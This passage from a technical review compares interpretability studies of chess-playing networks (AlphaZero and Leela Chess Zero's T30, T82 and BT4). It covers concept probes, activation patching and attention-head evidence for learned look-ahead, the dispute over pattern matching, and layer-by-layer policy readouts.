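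They report a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results for every concept. T30 first develops a strong representation of whether its king is in check, and soon afterwards it represents threats to the two queens. The pawn concepts are stronger in the earlier layers, which makes sense because a probe can find doubled pawns from the pieces' positions alone.

The two set-ups differ in several ways:

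| | AlphaZero (McGrath and colleagues) | T30 (Hammersborg and Strümke) |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 209, numerical and yes/no | 8, all yes/no |
| Checkpoints | Many, over a million training steps | 12 |
| Penalty λ for yes/no concepts | 0.01 or 0.1 | 0.001 or 0.01 |
| Reported score | On a separate test set, after choosing λ on validation data | The better of the two λ values, on validation data |
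| Comparison between runs or systems | By eye, two runs | By eye, against published AlphaZero plots |

The weaker penalty on the T30 probes (λ of 0.001 rather than 0.1) lets them use many more activations, so T30 could score higher than AlphaZero even if the two networks' activations were equally informative. Choosing the better of two results on the same data also raises the scores a little. Neither difference is likely to make a probe appear to find a concept that the network doesn't represent, especially since the random labels serve as a check, but both make close comparisons of the scores unreliable.

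Some concepts also differ slightly. Hammersborg and Strümke count an open file as contested when both players have rooks on it, while McGrath and colleagues also accept queens. Having more pieces than the opponent is a yes/no concept for T30, but the nearest equivalents for AlphaZero are numerical differences. The concepts for being in check, threats to the queens and doubled pawns match more closely.

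Timing is harder still to compare because the number of games behind each T30 checkpoint varies, and Hammersborg and Strümke say that they could not map their checkpoints directly onto AlphaZero's. They can compare the order in which concepts appear in T30 and AlphaZero, but not how much training each concept took. The two networks' policy heads also appear to differ in format, but the probes read only the body, so this difference could affect the probe results only through training.

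A bigger weakness is the choice of concepts. Any strong chess network has to detect check, because otherwise it would keep giving high probability to illegal moves. It also has to detect chances to win a queen. Finding these concepts in both networks therefore confirms that both play good chess, but it is weak evidence that they work alike in ways that other strong networks don't.

The more telling test would be whether T30 reproduces AlphaZero's less obvious results. In AlphaZero, probe accuracy for Stockfish's threats score peaks in an early layer and then falls sharply, and probes can no longer recover imbalance at the last layer. Chess itself gives no reason to expect either pattern. If accuracy for threats rose and fell the same way in T30, that would suggest a similar division of work between its layers. Hammersborg and Strümke did not include either concept, but outsiders could test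 both on T30's public checkpoints.

Even so, the T30 study makes it likely that AlphaZero's basic concept results come from the training method both systems share, self-play with search, rather than from a peculiarity of DeepMind's code or games. For these eight concepts, T30 seems a reasonable substitute for AlphaZero, both in what information is present and in roughly which layers hold it.

Hammersborg and Strümke also tried a method of their own. They trained a network to imitate another chess network's move probabilities, while an added component hid as many pieces from it as possible. A hidden piece can't influence the output, so the pieces that stay visible should be the ones that matter. But in a mate-in-one puzzle, the component gave low importance to the king White was about to mate. Its importance rose when they moved it to a less usual square. They suspect that the network could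 guess the king's usual square from the pieces around it. This result is about the imitating network, not the original, but probes could also pick up something that merely accompanies a concept.

### Concepts taken from the search

People supplied all the concepts so far, so the probes could find only what chess players already knew to look for. A second pair of studies, again one on AlphaZero and one on Lc0, started from each system's search instead.

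Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. For a given position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and compared it with worse lines from the same search tree. They then looked for a direction v in the activations of one layer that satisfies:

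minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T

Here z_t⁺ stands for the network's activations t moves into the good line, z_t⁻ for those at the same depth in a worse line, and T for the length of the line. The concept should be at least as strong along the good line as along the bad one. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality runs the other way. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small means that v involves few activations. (The working version must also exclude v = 0, which satisfies every inequality.)

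To choose the layers, Schut and colleagues recorded the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then counted how many independent directions each set spanned. In the last layer of the body, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and those from human games 7,857. For the raw inputs, the counts were nearly equal, at 728 and 730. They took this as a sign that the late layers might contain ideas that human games lack.

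Schut and colleagues first tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to a weaker AlphaZero checkpoint that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because human games explained them too well, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. For the concepts whose results they show, a checkpoint trained on positions illustrating the concept improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the concepts carry some usable information.

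Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts. They attempted one set, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for it, and attempted a new set. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the lines and 24 of 51 after. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

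The result is suggestive, but the study had no control group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for stranger moves in general, and that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They call it a proof of concept.

Poupart extended the idea to Lc0. He doesn't name the network in his main text, but it can't be T30 or one of the transformers because it has a convolutional body with squeeze-and-excitation units. It also has a moves-left head, so it dates from 2020 or later.

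Instead of solving for one direction at a time, Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, and then reconstructs the activations from them. He fed it the activations of the starting position together with those of a later position, from either the best line or a worse one. He divided the features into a common group c and a differentiating group d, and added a training penalty:

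‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs again mark the good and the bad line, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists of features entry by entry. The first term pushes the common features toward the same values in both lines. The second term is zero only if no d-feature is active in both, so each d-feature should describe one kind of line. If this worked well, the d-features would capture what distinguishes good plans from bad ones.

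The features only weakly separate good lines from bad ones. Poupart trained a linear probe to predict from the features whether a position came from the good or the bad line. With all the features, 58.4% of the positions the probe labelled good came from the good line. The figure was 57.5% with the d-features alone and 54.1% with the c-features alone. Guessing would give about 50%, because each training pair contains one good and one bad line. Poupart writes that the c-features did better than the d-features, but his table shows the opposite.

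Poupart illustrates the features with hand-picked examples. One feature seems to respond to the safety of pieces, and another to threats by rooks. These interpretations look plausible, but unlike Schut and colleagues, he did not test his features on chess players or on a weaker network.

The two studies' results can't be usefully compared. Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all of their candidate concepts and then measured whether the rest could be taught, while Poupart measured how well a whole dictionary separates good lines from bad ones. His low scores could come from the network, the autoencoder, or the way he sampled the worse lines, so they are not evidence that Lc0 lacks the kind of planning concepts that AlphaZero has. A fair comparison would apply one of the two methods, with the same filters and tests, to both systems.

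### From convolutional networks to transformers

None of these probe studies covers the transformers that recent work on Lc0 examines, and there seem to be no similar studies of them. When Sandmann and colleagues reviewed earlier research in 2025, they cited only the AlphaZero study for concept probing in chess engines, but they also omitted the T30 study, so their list is incomplete. Lin and colleagues come closest, but they work in the opposite direction. They start with a feature they found in BT4, guess what it stands for, and test the guess with a rule that a program can check.

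T82 and BT4 very likely have information about checks and threatened queens, because a strong network can hardly do without it. The layer at which a concept becomes readable may not carry over from AlphaZero, where it depends partly on convolution. Each convolution carries information one square further, so a bishop on a1 can't affect the activations on h8 until the seventh convolution (the input convolution plus three residual blocks of two each).

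McGrath and colleagues found signs of this gradual spread when they broke AlphaZero's activations down into recurring patterns without using labels. One pattern traces diagonal moves. In the first layer it covers moves of up to three squares, and longer moves appear only in later layers. They say this partly explains why the scores for threats rise gradually with depth. In T82, the first attention layer can already connect a1 and h8, so probes could detect the same concepts much earlier.

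Distance explains only the first few layers of the rise in AlphaZero's probe scores. Information can cross the whole board by the fourth layer, but many scores keep rising until about layer 10. The later rise presumably reflects further computation, such as combining several attacks on one square, and a transformer may need several layers for that too. Running the same probes on T30 and T82 would show how much of the rise depends on the architecture. Each network would need its own untrained-network control, because T82 has three times as many activations for a probe to use.

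Identical probe scores would not show that both networks compute a concept the same way. Suppose a probe on layer 8 detects a bishop's attack on the queen equally well in both networks. AlphaZero could have passed information about the bishop along the diagonal square by square, while a single attention head in T82 could have carried it directly from the bishop's square to the queen's. To distinguish these mechanisms, a researcher has to block one of the routes and see whether the network still finds the capture.

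## Interventions on future moves in Lc0's transformer

Jenner and colleagues tested whether T82 looks ahead, meaning that it represents specific moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose the current one. They altered and blocked information inside the network as it processed chess puzzles in which the right move makes sense only because of a later one. Some of their experiments work on any network that keeps separate activations for each square, but others need attention heads and so can't be run on AlphaZero.

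### How the puzzles were chosen

The puzzles come from Lichess. Each has a single winning move and a principal variation, which is the best line of play for both sides. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the solver plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second.

They started with 900,000 puzzles whose lines last at least three moves. To filter them, they used T82 and a much weaker Lc0 network called Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the dataset if it met three conditions:

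- Little Demon 2 gives each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less, so the puzzle is hard.
- T82 gives each of the solver's moves at least 50%, so it solves the puzzle.
- Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply is obvious and there is one definite third move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Diogo Cruz, who reused the dataset, gives stricter limits of 5% and 70% for Little Demon 2. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to improve their results. In a post about the work, lead author Erik Jenner explains that the team filtered the puzzles because early results on ordinary tactics puzzles were noisy and often small, and became cleaner as soon as they discarded the ones a weak network could solve.

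The filters also favour sacrifices. The opponent's reply captures the piece the solver has just moved in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. Nearly all the effects described below are stronger in these puzzles than in the other 17%.

### The square of the future move

In the knight puzzle introduced earlier, the sacrifice on g6 works because Black has only one reply. The knight checks the king on h8 and White's queen covers g8, so the pawn on h7 has to take the knight. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives mate. A player who looked only at the first move would see White lose a knight for nothing.

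To find an altered copy for activation patching, Jenner and colleagues' program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that lowered T82's probability for the sacrifice to below 10% but lowered Little Demon 2's log odds by no more than 0.2. It threw out candidates that were much better for the solver than the original position, because these often contain a different winning move, such as taking a queen. From the rest, it picked the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's future square and the king.

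They then patched one square in one layer at a time. In the early layers, h6 matters most, because it is the only square where the two inputs differ. In the late layers, g6 matters most, because the policy head uses the activations on that square to score the knight move. Neither result is evidence for or against look-ahead. In the middle layers, however, the largest effect comes from h4, a square that plays no part in White's first move.

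The same sequence appears across the whole dataset. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a demanding comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, then took whichever of the other 61 squares lowered the log odds most in each puzzle. That reduction averaged only 0.55, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

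The effect on individual puzzles varies a lot around the average. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner says that some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. Where there is an effect, the probability of the right move often drops from 50% or 60% to about 10%. Jenner and his colleagues looked at some of the puzzles without an effect and thought they could explain each one, but he concedes that this may not convince readers.

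The target square of the opponent's reply and the squares the pieces start from don't have a comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues don't know why. The reply may matter little because the filters made it obvious, or because weakening the opponent's best reply doesn't make the solver's first move worse. The format of T82's policy head may help explain why target squares matter. But patching gives a similar pattern when the researchers measure T82's predicted probability of winning instead of its move probabilities, so the effect isn't limited to the policy output.

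A researcher could run this experiment on AlphaZero or T30 by replacing the 256 numbers on h4 after any layer. The result would be harder to interpret, though, because after a few convolutions g4 or h5 may hold much of the same information as h4. Patching h4 alone could then have little effect even if the network relied on the future rook move. Patching a 3×3 block around h4 would reduce this problem but locate the information less precisely.

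### One attention entry out of 1.5 million

If T82 stores information about the third move on h4, that information has to reach g6 to affect the knight move's score. To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. L12H12, the twelfth head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 attention weights is the one that controls how much information moves from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the knight puzzle, this is the weight for information moving from h4 to g6.

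They then set that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. T82 has about 1.5 million attention weights, yet removing this one can change the chosen move. The head's layer also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square becomes more important after layer 12.

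Still, the effect stays below 1.5 in most puzzles, so L12H12 can't be the only route. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing the link from the third move to the first, so the head also seems to do something else in those puzzles.

A convolutional network has no equivalent of this weight. In AlphaZero, information needs at least two convolutions to get from h4 to g6, and it has to pass through g5 or h5. Zeroing a filter weight would disrupt the computation across the whole board, not just along this route. A researcher could instead block what h4 contributes to g5 and h5 in one layer, but the same information may leave h4 in an earlier or later layer.

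The more general claim, that information about the third move reaches the first move's square in time to affect the choice, doesn't depend on attention. Patching h4 and g6 at successive layers of T30 would show whether importance shifts from one square to the other as it does in T82, but not which component is responsible.

### Heads that follow piece movement

Jenner and colleagues inspected example positions and counted 22 attention heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. These heads are spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. The researchers found few or no queen heads, and suspect that the network handles queens by combining rook and bishop heads.

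They guessed that these heads help work out what a piece could do after a future move. If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could pass information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack, including the enemy king's. To test this, they blocked information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for that piece. For a rook moving from d4 to h4, they would zero the weights with which other squares attend to h4 in all 29 rook heads, except the weight for d4. This is meant to let the network still represent the rook's move but not what follows from it.

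The test included only puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, since shorter lines may leave few consequences to work out. The knight puzzle ends in mate on move three, so it illustrates the method but doesn't belong in this test. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for the other two piece types, or a random square in the correct heads, had little effect.

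This intervention affects far more puzzles than removing the single L12H12 weight, but it is also far larger. For a rook, it removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or about 1,800 in all. The controls show that the type of piece and the square both matter, but they don't show that the heads do nothing else. Jenner and colleagues expect the heads to serve simpler purposes too. A rook head presumably helps detect ordinary attacks by rooks already on the board.

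This result depends on the transformer even more than the L12H12 result does, because smolgen and the map of piece moves in T82's input make it easy to form a head that connects squares a rook's move apart. A comparable experiment in AlphaZero would have to remove whole channels, which would probably also stop the network from detecting attacks in the current position.

### A probe for the third move

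Patching shows that the activations on h4 matter, but not that they identify the third move. For this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. It compares the activations on the first move's target square with those on every other square, and gives each square y a probability of being the target of the third move:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the first and third moves, h_y stands for the 768 activations on square y, and c is a learned constant. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In the knight puzzle, the probe receives g6 as t₁ and should give its highest probability to h4. A second probe of the same form then predicts the moving piece's starting square, here d4.

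The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rises with depth and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reaches only 15% on a copy of T82 with random weights, so the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself.

The probe's 92% accuracy is easy to overrate, because the probe is given the first move and every puzzle has a nearly forced line that T82 finds. Jenner told Filan that if the probe were the only evidence, he would be wary of any claim about mechanisms. Subtracting the probe's direction often damages T82's play, but so do random changes of a similar size. The team also has no example in which adding such a direction makes T82 switch to another sensible move. Most of the causal evidence therefore comes from the patching experiments.

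The probe would be the easiest of the experiments to repeat on a convolutional network. Although it is modeled on an attention head, it needs only a list of activations for each square. On T30 or AlphaZero, h_y would have 256 numbers instead of 768, and U and V together would have about 16,000 weights instead of 49,000. Anyone could run the probe on T30, and DeepMind could also run it on AlphaZero's network.

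### Longer lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz repeated these experiments on the same adapted T82 and extended them to the fifth and seventh moves. He used the original dataset for lines of three and five moves and collected about 2,200 new puzzles for seven-move lines, which have four moves by the solver and three by the opponent.

Cruz suspected that the averages mixed several kinds of position, so he sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. He labeled each puzzle with one digit per move, giving each new target square the next number. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. In a 11223, the solver moves to a square and the opponent captures there, the same happens on a second square, and the solver finishes on a third.

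The effect of patching a future square depends mostly on how that move relates to the two before it:

| The solver's last move, the reply and the solver's next move | Three-move puzzles | Five-move puzzles | Effect of patching the next move's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the solver then plays elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
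| The opponent moves a piece, and the solver captures it | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The same order holds for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. Cruz takes this as a sign that T82 uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances. Head L12H12 supports this idea, since in 11223 puzzles it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's. Some groups of puzzles don't fit. In 12334 puzzles, for example, Cruz's rule predicts a link from the fifth move to the first, but the head mainly connects the third to the first.

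Cruz describes T82 as processing information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its square has a small effect, and the probe for it does only slightly better on T82 than on a random network. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger, at least in puzzles with two captures in a row. The probes also predict the opponent's moves fairly well, although patching the squares of those moves has no clear direct effect. T82 may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't detect.

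L12H12 is more specialised than the first study suggested. It matters most in 112 puzzles, especially those that end in mate. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head has a strong effect. A different head, L12H17, connects the third move to the first in some five-move puzzles and is more active when there is no mate. The claim that T82 moves information about future moves back to the present through L12H12 therefore holds for one kind of tactic. If T82 uses different components for different puzzles, a researcher looking for a matching component in AlphaZero has to compare the same kind of puzzle in both networks.

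### Whether T82 compares lines

Jenner and colleagues test only whether the network follows a single line of play. They call this "look-ahead" and reserve "search" for comparing several lines. A network could look ahead without searching. For example, it might follow one promising line and, if that line ends badly, fall back on a safe-looking move without examining where that move leads.

Cruz looked for signs of a comparison in puzzles where T82 assigns a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves, A and B. He also required a probability of at least 70% for the second and third moves of both lines, and he excluded lines that end in mate. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met all his conditions.

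Patching the first square of line B made T82 more likely to choose A, and patching the first square of line A made it more likely to choose B. This is expected because the probabilities add up to 1, so any probability one move loses goes to others. Patching the square of line B's third move often had the same result, which is more informative because it shows that T82's preference for A depends partly on what would happen later in B. The groups of puzzles in the plots are small, with 36 to 111 in each, and the effects are weaker than in puzzles with one good line.

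The findings show that T82 represents the continuations of both lines and that each continuation affects the choice. They don't show a step where the network compares the two. L12H12 appears to handle the lines separately, each with its own link from the third move to the first. The two scores may interact only when the policy head turns them into probabilities.

Jenner described to Filan a more direct test that his team never published. In a few hand-made positions, two different first moves led to mate. When the team disrupted one of the two, T82 still judged the position to be winning. When they disrupted both, its evaluation fell by more than one would expect from the two separate effects. A network that checks whether *either* move wins would behave this way. But the team had no way to find many such positions automatically, so the evidence is still anecdotal.

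### Look-ahead or memorised patterns

The main objection to the look-ahead interpretation came from a commenter on the post about Jenner and colleagues' work. The commenter accepts the measurements but argues that a network that had learned only patterns would produce all of them.

To learn the knight sacrifice, such a network might start by learning that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, something covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Training would then add exceptions for positions where the move fails, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. After enough games, the network would have a detailed pattern that spans three moves, without ever playing through the moves and examining the resulting position.

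This network would still need to represent whether the rook can use h4. It would probably store that fact on h4, and patching h4 would ruin its choice. The commenter concludes that these methods can't tell the two explanations apart even in principle, because the network needs the same information under both, and they differ only in how it arrives at that information.

The difference should appear in unfamiliar positions. If no training game had contained a bishop dropping back to block this mate, a network that works through the moves could still combine what it has learned about bishops and about blocking checks, and reject the sacrifice, while a network that relies on stored patterns would play it. The commenter proposed testing this by removing one tactical theme from the data used to train a network to predict mate, but keeping it in the data used to train the network to choose moves.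 If the network looks ahead, it should still be able to predict mates that involve the removed theme.

No one involved ran that experiment, but the same critic later tried an easier one on composed chess problems, which differ from the positions that arise in games. If a network picks the first move because it has found the mate, it should also predict a win. An Lc0 network chose the right first move in just over half of 1,895 problems with a single winning move. When it chose the right first move in a forced mate, it gave White only about a 40% chance of winning, compared with about 30% when it chose wrongly. It also did no worse on longer mates than on short ones, whereas a player who calculates would find the longer ones harder.

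This is a good argument against the idea that the network generally solves problems by calculating to the end, but it has less force against the published experiments. Jenner answered that the composed problems are so hard that the network often finds the first move by luck, because it happens to look natural. To avoid such lucky solutions, his team had filtered out puzzles that a weak network could solve. In the remaining puzzles, the predicted result does depend on the future move, since patching the third move's square lowers T82's estimate of its winning chances. The critic also accepted that a network relying mostly on patterns, with some look-ahead, could have produced the results.

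In reply to the original objection, Jenner said that patterns and look-ahead lie on a continuous scale. A network could learn the sacrifice for these exact squares, learn it for the mirror image too, or learn more broadly that a pawn on h7 can't really protect g6 when moving it exposes the king. With enough steps like these, a pattern becomes a general method. He places T82 somewhere in the middle, and considers the attention heads the best evidence that it isn't at the memorising end, because the same heads do similar work in many different positions.

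The attention-head results make it unlikely that T82 only memorised a list of tactics. If it had learned each tactic separately, one weight in one head probably wouldn't carry the crucial information across so many unrelated puzzles. But T82 could reuse the same parts for many tactics without having learned a general procedure, and the experiments don't test tactics that were absent from training. Cruz says he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. "Look-ahead" is a fair name for these results if it means only that information about specific future moves affects the network's choice of move.

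Jenner informally observed that T82's look-ahead mechanisms are much less common in random positions than in the puzzles, and he considers it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength. He guesses that the network always does some look-ahead, because a network can't easily switch it off, but that simpler rules already settle the move in quiet positions.

The dispute has limited bearing on AlphaZero. The critic argues that any network that reliably solves the knight puzzle must have information about h4, whatever its architecture. If so, AlphaZero's activations are more likely to contain the future move too, provided its raw network can solve such puzzles. The disagreement is about how the network obtains the information, and T82's attention heads are a poor guide to how AlphaZero would do this, because AlphaZero has no attention heads.

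### What the filters leave out

The experiments use only puzzles that T82 solves and Little Demon 2 doesn't, so they explain how T82 does better than a very weak network but don't show that weaker networks lack look-ahead. Little Demon 2 might look ahead in easier puzzles, but the filters removed every puzzle it solves.

It would be especially misleading to treat the filter as a comparison of attention and convolution, because Little Demon 2 is tiny as well as convolutional. AlphaZero's body has about 60 times as many weights, and T82 has well over 200 times as many. Nobody can tell from this comparison whether Little Demon 2 fails because of its layers or its size.

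Requiring T82 to solve the puzzle creates a different problem. When T82 fails, nobody knows which line led to its move, so there is no particular third move to look for. Sandmann and colleagues' tests on failed puzzles suggest that success isn't essential to the effect, but the requirement would still distort a comparison with T30. T30 would be at a disadvantage on puzzles chosen because T82 solves them, and a missing effect might only mean that T30 hadn't found the move.

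A fair test would require a new selection of puzzles, limited to those that both T30 and T82 solve and Little Demon 2 doesn't. It would also need new altered positions, because the original program selected its positions by their effect on T82. The researcher would have to fine-tune T30 to work without earlier positions, as Jenner and colleagues did with T82, or at least check that invented histories don't affect the result.

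The AlphaZero studies don't fill this gap. Jenner and colleagues note that neither McGrath and colleagues nor Schut and colleagues specifically tested for look-ahead. The closest result is the AlphaZero probe for mate threats, which concerns a single move by the opponent and involves no intervention. Hammersborg and Strümke's eight concepts for Lc0's T30 don't include a future move by the player to move. The tools for such work are spreading, however. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a blog post with nearly the same title as the original paper, tries to reproduce its findings with lczerolens, a software library for interpreting chess networks.

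If patching the third move's square in T30 had a large effect, this kind of look-ahead would clearly not depend on attention, and AlphaZero would very probably have it too. A small effect would be ambiguous, because convolution may have spread the information over several squares, but the probe could help to interpret it. If the probe found the third move in T30's activations, the next step would be to patch larger areas. If it failed on puzzles that T30 solves, that would be the first real evidence that the two designs reach the same moves in different ways.

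## Layer-by-layer readouts and sparse features in Lc0's transformers

The look-ahead experiments used puzzles that T82 solves, so they could not show what happens inside the network when it picks the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues read off T82's move probabilities after every layer and found thousands of puzzles in which the right move has the highest probability partway through the network but not at the end. Lin and colleagues split BT4's layers into sparse features to trace which ones support each candidate move. Both studies rely on tools built for transformers, but researchers could test some of the findings on AlphaZero or T30.

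### Reading T82's moves after each layer

The standard logit lens doesn't fit T82, because the network normalises its running sum twice in every layer. The policy head was trained on activations that have gone through all of these normalisations, but activations taken after layer 5 (of layers 0 to 14) have yet to go through 18 of them.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the network to the end but set the output of every later attention part and MLP to zero. Each remaining normalisation then does only this to a square's 768 numbers h:

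h_new = γ · (h − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those numbers, recomputed at each step, and γ is the set of 768 learned scaling factors. LayerNorm normally also adds a learned constant to each number. Sandmann and colleagues leave these constants out because they count the constants as contributions from the later layers. Keeping them changes the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

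They chose not to train a small translator from each layer to the final output, because it would learn to reproduce the final answer and hide the disagreements they were looking for.

AlphaZero wouldn't need the adaptation. If a researcher sets the convolutions' contribution g to zero in every later block, the block formula becomes z_l = ReLU(z_{l−1}). The activations have already passed through a ReLU, so a second one changes nothing. A researcher could therefore read AlphaZero's policy after layer 10 by feeding that layer's activations to the policy head, and could do the same with T30. Sandmann and colleagues mention one precedent from 2023, when Haoxing Du applied a logit lens to Leela Zero, a convolutional Go network, but only to measure how far each layer's output is from the final one.

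### Playing strength by layer

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the readouts were meaningful by entering them in a round-robin chess tournament. The policies from the input and from each layer played one game per side from each of 200 openings, always choosing their top move. An Lc0 network with a known rating was included to set the rating scale.

| Policy read after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 (full network) |
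|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1,082 | 1,117 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

Playing strength rises by about 640 points up to layer 5, by only 89 over the next five layers, and by almost 1,200 over the last four, with about 600 of those coming from the last layer. The pattern was similar when the same policies played as bots on Lichess. The full network's ratings there, between 2,099 and 2,306, are well below the 2,600 that Jenner and colleagues report for T82, perhaps because these bots faced only other bots.

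Each layer's ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12, while the probabilities are about equally spread out at every depth. The late layers therefore reorder the moves rather than add probability to a move that early layers already ranked first.

A middle layer with a low rating may still hold a lot of chess information. Training adjusted the policy head only to the last layer's output, so the head may miss information that an earlier layer stores in another form or on another square. The rating starts to climb steeply around layer 12, which is also where head L12H12 brings information about the third move to the first move's square. This may be a coincidence, since nobody has tested how much of the gain comes from that head.

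In AlphaZero, many probe scores level off around layer 10, and McGrath and colleagues guessed that the later layers select the move. T82's playing strength plateaus and then rises steeply across its layers, which would fit a similar split, but probe scores and playing strength measure different things. Running the tournament with T30's layers would give a direct comparison.

### Puzzles that T82 solves and then loses

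Sandmann and colleagues use the term "forgotten puzzle" when the correct first move is the top choice after some earlier layer but not in the output. In one example, Black can force mate in two, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check. This move has a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the output, where a queen retreat to c8 leads with 37%. When the researchers run the network on the position after the capture, the value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning. For the position after the retreat, it gives Black less than 1%.

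They collected such puzzles from Lichess with nearly the same filters as the look-ahead experiments. They also required T82 to give each of the solver's later moves more than 50% probability after the earlier correct moves had been played, so the network can finish the combination once the first move is made. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that T82 solves. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and T82 plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of them.

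The count alone doesn't prove that the middle layers computed the solutions. Early layers favour captures and checks in general, and more than three quarters of the solutions are captures, so an early layer can rank the correct move first by chance. In the example, the capture on f1 already ranks first after layer 0, when the network has applied attention only once.

For this reason, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again has a large effect in the middle and late layers. The effect is larger than they would expect from a random square in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test. A probe finds the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Zeroing the single link in L12H12 from the third move's square to the first move's square lowers the log odds of the correct move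 by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, as it does in solved ones.

A further test asks whether the middle layers need this information to put the right move on top. In 2,068 of the puzzles, patching reveals look-ahead and the correct move still leads after layer 13. The researchers cut links in these puzzles and counted how often the correct move lost its lead:

| Links set to zero | Correct move loses the lead after layer 13 |
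|---|---|
| L12H12's link from the third move's square to the first's | 29.9% |
| L12H12's strongest other link | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead link in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other link in both heads | 7.5% |

L13H3 is one of the extra heads that *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* linked to look-ahead. The controls show that the intermediate solution often depends on the look-ahead links, but in more than half of these puzzles the correct move keeps its lead without those links. Sandmann and colleagues treat the percentages as lower bounds because the information may take other routes. They may be right, but simpler patterns could also explain some of the remaining cases. So look-ahead operates in most forgotten puzzles, and the experiments show that it produces the intermediate solution in some of them.

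The value head's output also doesn't indicate that the network has found a win. On forgotten puzzles it predicts a win with an average probability of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% on solved ones. The critic of the look-ahead interpretation had argued that a network that has found a mate should also predict a win. Sandmann and colleagues reply that the value head estimates the result of the moves T82 would play. They averaged the value head's evaluations after every legal move, weighted by T82's move probabilities, and got 23.0%, close to the direct prediction. The low figure is therefore consistent with the network finding a win that the policy fails to play, but it doesn't confirm that the network found one.

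### Where the right move loses

Most of the reversal happens in the last layer's MLP. The correct move leads in about 44% of the forgotten puzzles after layer 13 and in 63.4% after the last layer's attention part, so this attention part seems to help the correct move. By definition, the correct move leads in none of these puzzles after the MLP that follows.

The last layer still does more good than harm on these puzzles. The correct move leads after layer 13 in only 76.7% of the 23,601 solved puzzles, so the last layer corrects about 5,500 of them. It replaces the correct move with a wrong one in about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles. Late layers also discard many wrong moves, and a network that always chose the leading move after layer 13 would play much worse.

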